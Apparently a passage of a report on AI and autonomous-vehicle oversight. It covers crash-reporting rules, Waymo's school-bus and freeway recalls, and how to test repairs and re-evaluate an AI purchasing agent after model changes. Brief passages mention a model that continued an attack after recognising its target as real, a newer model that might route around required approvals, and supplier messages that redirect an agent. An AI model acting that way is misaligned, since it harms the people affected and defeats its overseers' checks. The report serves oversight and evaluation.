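Good behaviour in one run can also be misleading. Another model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, and in July Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign, but the same model continued the attack in most later replays. Anthropic was also judging its own product, so it has given METR access to the transcripts and to its staff for an independent investigation lasting at least eight weeks.

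Investigators can use an AI agent's explanation as a lead and test it. Suppose the purchasing agent bought ten times too many bearings, and its explanation is that it overlooked the change to boxes of ten. Engineers can restore the saved catalogue page, disconnect the payment service and repeat the decision 50 times, then another 50 times with the box size at the top of the page. If the number of wrong orders falls from 45 to 3, the explanation is probably right. If it stays at 45, they need to look for another cause.

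### Who must report what

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Made public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crash order, since 16 June 2025 | Crash involving a death, hospital transport, an airbag, a struck pedestrian or cyclist, or, for driverless systems, a tow-away | Five days | NHTSA | Yes, monthly, with redactions |
| US crash order, lesser driverless crashes | Damage above $1,000, or less if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | NHTSA | Yes, monthly, with redactions |
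| California police notices, 2026 | An officer issues a notice for a driverless car's alleged traffic violation | 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as a danger | DMV | Subject to public records law |
| EU AI Act, expected from December 2027 for listed uses | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread violation or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authority | Not routinely |
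| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State emergency services office; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| EU financial resilience rules (DORA), since January 2025 | Major technology incident at a financial firm | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it; then an update and a final report | Financial regulator | Anonymised annual totals |

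The first deadline in the table starts when a company receives notice of a crash, which can come from a car's data, a lawsuit or a news story. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the company must report the crash even if it has not verified the facts, as long as the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. A car can count as involved without touching anything, for example if its braking contributed to a collision between two other cars. If the company learns something materially new, it must send an update by the 15th of the following month. Late or untruthful reports can bring penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a limit of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

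California's 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines are for companies to pass on police notices, not to report crashes. According to the California State Assembly, the notices start from 1 January 2026, although the DMV did not finalise its wider rules until 28 April. Those rules also require companies to send the DMV their crash reports in the federal format, and they would still have to do so if the federal government dropped its own reporting requirement.

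The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report once it has established a reasonable likelihood that its system was responsible, so it can delay more easily than a carmaker, which must report an allegation. Like registration, this duty depends on the definition in the high-risk rules that the EU postponed. In practice, it starts in December 2027 for listed uses and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

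SB 53, a California law on the most capable AI models, requires developers to report only catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or a loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The four Claude incidents injured nobody, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, so they appear to fall outside these categories.

The financial rules cover events that compromise a firm's computer systems, so they might not cover terrible decisions by a trading agent whose systems are working. None of the rules in the table would normally require a manufacturer to report that its purchasing agent had bought 4,000 bearings by mistake or had paid a criminal. Other companies using the same model would probably learn of the problem only if the manufacturer told the model's developer.

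### How much carmakers should have to report

In March 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on extending its crash-reporting order for three years. Consumer Reports supported the extension and asked for more openness. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, objected to the order in its current form. NHTSA responded to both in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) and left the order unchanged for now, though it plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

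NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours and that complying with the order takes the industry 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319 under the previous version. The carmakers reply that they have to examine every crash they hear about to decide whether it must be reported. They received about 18,000 injury, death and damage claims a year from 2018 to 2022. Checking each one for half an hour would add 9,000 hours a year, though many of those claims would not involve automation.

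The carmakers' complaint is mainly about driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person watches the road. A version of it was available in about half of new US cars by the 2025 model year, and the carmakers want it removed from the order. But NHTSA estimates that driver assistance accounts for only about 8,100 of the 19,208 hours, and driverless systems for about 11,100. The driverless figure allows for 5,425 crashes a year, while the California State Assembly counted 927 that companies reported in the year to June 2026. At two hours each, those reports would have taken about 1,850 hours, or roughly one employee's working year across the whole industry.

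The carmakers also want to count only crashes in which the system was on within five seconds of the crash, as a UN rule on driver assistance does. Pony.ai's crash would still qualify, because its system shut down less than 2.5 seconds beforehand. But if software put a car in a dangerous position and the driver took control ten seconds before the crash, the company would no longer have to report it. NHTSA kept the 30-second window to allow for handovers and for confusion about who is driving.

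The carmakers are right that crash counts mean little without mileage. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns against treating the data as representative, and notes that a company whose cars transmit more information may report more crashes because it learns of more. The agency regards the order as an early warning system and says it can request mileage during an investigation. Driverless car companies already have to give California their total miles, so sending the same figure to NHTSA would take little extra work.

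Consumer Reports objects that a company can avoid the duty to report crashes by not learning about them. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio involving its BlueCruise driver assistance from a social media post two weeks later. It learned of another in Philadelphia after a month, when federal investigators called. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed that programme to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports wants to require any company that can receive such data to look for crashes. That would remove the advantage of not looking, but a carmaker could still avoid this duty by building cars that transmit less. Regulators would therefore also need to set a minimum for what cars must record and send.

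Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three details confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operating limits, and the written description of the crash. Competitors could learn something from the first two. Withholding the description is harder to justify, since the crash happened on a public road, and Consumer Reports says such details should rarely be confidential. NHTSA cannot share confidential details even with state governments, which may be deciding whether the same cars can stay on their roads.

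NHTSA also declined to require reports of near misses, because they would add to the burden. About six weeks later, its head told driverless car companies to address a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). The order requires companies to report such interference only if there is a crash. The closed-lane incidents that led to Waymo's freeway ban involved no collision.

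Requiring a report for every hard stop would overwhelm the agency with paperwork. Requiring reports only for a short list of rare and serious events, such as entering a closed road or blocking an ambulance, would take far less work. At NHTSA's figure of two hours per report, Waymo's 11 closed-lane incidents would have taken 22 hours to write up.

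## Checking the fix and changing the permission to operate

After an incident, the operator usually repairs the software and wants to keep operating. But the repaired software is a new version, and much of the evidence in the safety case describes the old one. The operator needs new evidence that the repair works and has not caused another fault. Whoever granted permission to operate has to decide how much of that permission the system should keep until the evidence is available.

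### An update that sent cars past school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has swung out its stop sign, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a school bus and then drove past it. Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicts other road users' behaviour. Waymo's cars were already programmed to move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was holding up the school bus, so the car drove on.

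The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the release. The fault came from how the two parts worked together, so engineers who tested only the new predictions could have missed it. A repair can also cause a fault through the way it works with existing parts.

### Testing the repair

Engineers should first reproduce the failure. They can rebuild one of the bus stops in a simulator, run the old software and confirm that the car drives off too early. If the old software passes, the test can't show that the new software has fixed anything. Once the old software fails and the new software passes, engineers can vary the scene by putting the bus on the far side of the road, hiding its lights behind a truck, or having other drivers go past.

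Engineers then have to check whether the repair has caused new faults. Waymo's repair stops the software from prioritizing keeping out of the way over staying still for a school bus. A repaired car might fail to move when an ambulance comes up behind it, so engineers should test for that and rerun the tests that the old version passed.

Releasing the repair in steps limits the harm if the developers have missed something. Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. Updating a small group of cars first can reveal an obvious new fault within days, such as cars staying stopped after the bus has gone, but it can't show whether a rare violation now happens less often.

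The company should also set its measure of success before the release, and count every illegal pass, whatever the cause. A company that counts only the passes caused by the original fault can report success while its cars keep passing buses illegally for other reasons.

### How many clean encounters are enough

Suppose a fleet passes a stopped school bus illegally once in every 5,000 encounters, and the company then repairs the software. By the rule of three, n encounters without a violation put the 95% upper bound on the new rate at about 3/n. To show any improvement, the company needs

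3/n < 1/5,000, so n > 15,000.

Showing that the repair has removed at least 90% of violations requires getting the upper bound on the violation rate below 1 in 50,000, which takes 150,000 encounters without a violation.

When NHTSA opened its investigation of the school-bus violations in October 2025, Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week. If a fleet of that size met a stopped school bus every 250 miles (an invented figure), it would have 8,000 encounters a week. It would then take about two school weeks to show an improvement and about 19 to show a 90% reduction.

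A repair also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that cut violations by exactly 90% would have only a 5% chance of getting through 150,000 encounters without a violation, while one that cut them by 99% would have a 74% chance.

These figures treat the old rate as known, but the company has to estimate it. Suppose the estimate comes from 12 violations in 60,000 encounters, and the fleet then has m clean encounters after the repair. If the repair had changed nothing, each of the 12 violations would have had a 60,000/(60,000 + m) chance of falling in the earlier period. The chance that all 12 did so is

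(60,000 / (60,000 + m))¹²,

which drops to 5% when m is about 17,000. The company therefore needs 17,000 clean encounters instead of 15,000 to show an improvement, and 170,000 instead of 150,000 to show a 90% reduction. It may need more still if it started the repair after an unlucky run of violations, because the rate would then have fallen somewhat anyway.

A failed repair can be detected sooner. If the repair had removed 90% of violations, the fleet would have less than a 4% chance of two or more violations in its first 15,000 encounters. A company that promised a 90% reduction should treat two violations in that period as a sign that the repair has failed, and act on it.

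### Violations after the school-bus repair

Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case of the fault on 22 September 2025, and in October its engineers identified the cause while studying a rise in such events. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around a stopped bus. On 30 October a Waymo safety committee decided to release a repair outside the normal schedule.

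All affected cars had the repair by 17 November. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations office, later wrote to Waymo about a letter that listed 19 violations in Austin, Texas. She asked whether the company had stopped driving at the times it had been asked to avoid, whether it had a repair, and whether it would file a recall. NHTSA then issued *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) on 3 December.

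Waymo's safety board had decided on a recall the day before, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said the company had to recognise when "our behavior should be better", according to The Washington Times. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. It reported 12 police citations between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. Every car already had the repair, so the recall did not change how the cars drove, but it put on the public record a claim that regulators could check.

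The violations continued. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the federal accident investigator's preliminary account, the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A staff member in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car.

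The car had stopped correctly, and the repair may have worked as Waymo intended. This violation happened because a person gave the car a wrong answer, which a change to the car's priorities could not prevent. Waymo would have needed to improve how its staff answer such questions, or stop the car from acting on a "No" while its cameras showed flashing lights.

By late January the Austin school district had documented 23 violations, and its spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that they had continued after the recall. The district's buses had cameras, so it could count violations without relying on Waymo. Even so, NHTSA did not formally question the repair until more than nine months later, on 6 November 2026, when it opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)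 reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the repair was complete.

The repair may have helped even though most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total count is hidden and that the query is not a finding. Suppose the count covers two school months before the repair and eight after it, and the fleet size stayed constant. At an unchanged rate, 80% of the incidents would fall after the repair. If only 60% did, the monthly rate would have dropped by more than half. If 95% did, it would have risen almost fivefold. Most incidents would follow the repair in either case, so NHTSA needs the number of bus encounters in each period.

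Waymo replies that it has had no citations since March. If so, a later change may have fixed the remaining causes, and NHTSA's statement could also be true. But schools close for the summer, many violations happen where no camera or police officer records them, and the first violation Waymo found brought no citation. The company could make a stronger case by publishing how many stopped buses its cars have met since March and how it checked for illegal passes.

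### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned construction zone on 11 April, and five similar events followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learn of closures and respond to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

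Waymo says these events happened because the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second fault resembles the one with school buses, where the software also put a less important goal first. Better information about planned closures would not have corrected this second fault.

Waymo's safety board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. In the first version of the filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements and new procedures without giving details. According to the 2 July version, the new software recognises construction zones better, gives them priority over other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also changed its procedures so that remote staff can give more help to a car that has entered a zone.

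Waymo began updating its cars on 16 June, began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and finished the updates on 29 June. The filing describes what the repair does but gives no test results, no number of closures that repaired cars had handled successfully, and no target that they had to meet. The public record therefore does not show what evidence persuaded Waymo to return to freeways. According to its statement to Quartz (2026), the company had restricted its freeway service voluntarily, so it could also lift the restriction without proving to anyone outside the company that the repair worked.

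Recall rules require follow-up reports, and Alex Ansley, who heads NHTSA's recall management division, told Waymo to send eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones. Such reports mainly track how many vehicles have received the remedy. That count is useful when millions of owners have to take their cars to a garage, but Waymo had updated its whole fleet in two weeks. Reports on how often the updated cars still entered construction zones would have been more useful.

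The problem returned in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents by 6 November. That day Waymo released an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three more cars entered coned-off lanes on 9 November, and the DMV barred Waymo from freeways two days later. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports the DMV's view that the incursions had recurred despite corrective actions and restrictions.

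Waymo's filings list 13 incidents in April and May and 11 in October and November, but these totals aren't enough to tell whether the June repair helped. If the cars passed many more closures in the autumn, the rate of incidents per closure may have fallen. The incidents also come in clusters, with seven on one day in May. If several cars enter the same closure, the incidents after the first add little evidence about how often the software misreads closures, but they do show that the company was too slow to warn the rest of the fleet.

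Press reports give different numbers of recalled vehicles, partly because they mix up the recalls. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that gave 3,871 for the November recalls, but that is the figure in the June filing. The first two counts below come from the filings, and the last two come from Rivers' account of the November recall documents.

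| Filed | Fault | Vehicles | Repair at the time of filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | Complete |
| 17 June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Updates had just begun |
| 19 November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | In development; cars stay off freeways |
| 19 November 2026 | Responding to police who direct traffic at junctions | 4,488 | Complete |

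The last recall followed a collision in which a car was obeying an officer's directions until something briefly blocked the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). NHTSA's figure of 2,895 is the number of vehicles in its school-bus query, not a recall count.

### Restricting a permit instead of suspending it

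Under California's freeway ban, Waymo could still carry passengers on ordinary streets. The DMV's April 2026 rules allow this kind of graduated response. The agency can limit a company's fleet size, operating area or hours, or require a person aboard. In August 2023, before it had these powers, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated several crashes. Cruise agreed, but the DMV's formal remedy was suspension, which it used two months later.

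The choice of restriction should depend on the fault. A company can restrict its own purchasing agents in similar ways.

| Restriction | Suits | Weakness | For a purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer vehicles | Problems that grow with the fleet, such as blocked junctions | Each remaining car is as likely to fail as before | Run fewer agents |
| Smaller area | Hazards found in known places, such as freeways | The fault may also appear elsewhere | Allow fewer suppliers |
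| Fewer hours | Hazards at known times, such as school runs | Hazards do not always keep to a timetable | Run only while buyers are at work |
| A person aboard | Faults that nobody yet understands | Costly, and attention fades | Have a buyer approve each order |
| Full suspension | Serious danger everywhere, or an operator whose reports the regulator can't trust | Ends the whole service | Cancel the agent's credentials |

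The wording of a restriction matters too. School districts in Atlanta and Austin asked Waymo not to offer rides while pupils were arriving or leaving, according to Education Week. A ban on rides alone would not have covered the Austin car of 12 January, which was empty, so the restriction would have to cover driving at those times to protect the children.

Full suspension gives a company the strongest reason to fix a problem quickly. It also takes away a service that may be safer than human drivers on most trips, so a regulator with no other power may hesitate to suspend it. A restriction is easier to impose early, but it works only if the operator reports honestly what happens in the remaining service and the regulator understands the fault well enough to exclude the right conditions. If Waymo's cars also misread cones on city streets, barring them from freeways protects only some road workers.

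To get the restriction lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The DMV will review the corrective steps the company submits and has given no timeline.

A clean record during the restriction will not show that the fix works, because cars that never use a freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction covers driverless testing as well as the public service. Potter reports that Waymo can still test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, which is the obvious source of new evidence. If 50 test cars each passed four closures a night, they would need 15 nights without a failure to put the upper bound on the failure rate at one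 in 1,000 closures, and 150 nights to put it at one in 10,000. Waymo would have to count a closure as a failure whenever the specialist took over, unless a replay showed that the car would have stayed out by itself. It would also need to test at many different closures.

"Reliably" doesn't specify a pass mark, and the DMV should set a number before it sees the results. It could then let Waymo back onto freeways in stages, starting with a few cars in daylight and later adding night driving, when much of the roadwork takes place. If even one car entered a closed lane, the DMV could move the fleet back a stage. Waymo would know what it had to achieve, and the DMV would be less exposed to pressure from a company that wants freeway access or a public alarmed by a recent video.

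### Change plans agreed in advance

Waymo can release new driving software without asking NHTSA first, but makers of medical devices generally need a new review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Software that improves with retraining could therefore require repeated reviews. Since December 2022, US law has allowed an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The company submits the plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes described in it without a new submission each time.

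Under FDA guidance, the company should list the specific changes it expects to make. For each change, it should explain how it will collect data, retrain and test the system, and release the new version, and what results that version must achieve. It should also assess the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination.

Suppose a program flags possible strokes on adults' brain scans and finds 92% of them. Its plan might let the company retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as every version still finds at least 92% of strokes in scans the developers have not used before, with no more false alarms than before. The plan could not let the program read children's scans, because changes have to stay within the device's intended use. If a new version found only 90%, the company would keep the old one.

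The threshold needs to compare every version with the original. If the plan instead allowed each version to be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could take the program from 92% to 82% without breaking the rule. The company also needs new test scans from time to time, because developers who keep testing on the same ones will gradually fit the program to them.

Regulators could use such plans for driverless cars. A plan might let a company update its maps freely, require a standard set of simulated and track tests when the company changes how the software predicts traffic, and require a new review before the cars use freeways. It would also commit the company to a measure of success before each release. Waymo's public account of its June repair seems to include no measure set in advance.

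But a stroke program produces one kind of answer, which the company can compare with a doctor's diagnosis, while a change to driving software can affect how a car behaves in thousands of situations. Waymo's August 2025 release changed how its software predicts the behaviour of others, and a plan's tests would have caught the fault only if they had included a car waiting long enough beside a stopped school bus. The plan should therefore also commit the company to counting violations after each release and restoring the previous version if the count rises.

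### When another company changes the model

A manufacturer whose purchasing agent runs on another company's language model can't plan every change in advance, because the model's developer decides when to change it. The manufacturer can still decide which changes will trigger a new evaluation and how much of the evaluation to repeat.

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The model version, or the company supplying the model | The whole evaluation, including attacks; then a start with lower spending limits |
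| The developer's filters, or the way it runs the model | A sample of ordinary orders, with checks for new refusals and delays |
| The agent's instructions | The same sample, and every hazard that the new wording affects |
| A tool, data source or spending limit | The list of hazards, and tests of the complete system with the new permission |
| Nothing in the system, but many new suppliers or products | A check that the old test cases still resemble real orders |

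A new version needs testing even if it scores higher on benchmarks. A more capable model may take more steps on its own, or find a permitted way around an approval that the old one always waited for.

To compare two versions, the manufacturer can give both the same 5,000 past orders and have staff study only the orders on which the versions differ. Suppose there are 60 of these, and the new version is right on 40 and the old one on the other 20. The new version makes 20 fewer mistakes overall, but it also makes 20 that the old one avoided. If 15 of those 20 mistakes involve goods sold by weight, the manufacturer should have a person approve orders for such goods until it has solved the problem. Staff also need to check some orders on which the versions agree, because both may have made the same mistake.

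Because the same version can give different results from run to run, staff should first run the old version twice on the same orders. If those two runs differ on 50 orders, 60 differences between the old and new versions are weak evidence that the new version behaves differently.

To detect changes that the developer makes without renaming the model, the manufacturer can run the same 300 test orders every morning with the payment service disconnected. If a change affects 1% of decisions, the chance that at least one of the 300 orders gets a different decision is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Staff would again have to allow for the model's ordinary variation, for example by using orders on which it has always given the same answer.

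The manufacturer also needs time to evaluate the new version. If the evaluation takes three weeks and the developer withdraws the old version with two weeks' notice, the factory has to run an untested agent for a week or do without one. The contract should therefore guarantee a period when both versions are available. If the developer refuses, the manufacturer can have a person approve every order until the evaluation is finished.

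Requiring a complete evaluation before every change would sometimes make the agent less safe. If the developer fixes a flaw that lets suppliers' messages redirect the model, waiting three weeks to install the fix would leave the factory open to an attack that criminals may already know about. The manufacturer should install the fix after a short test, lower the agent's daily limit, and restore the limit once the rest of the evaluation is complete.
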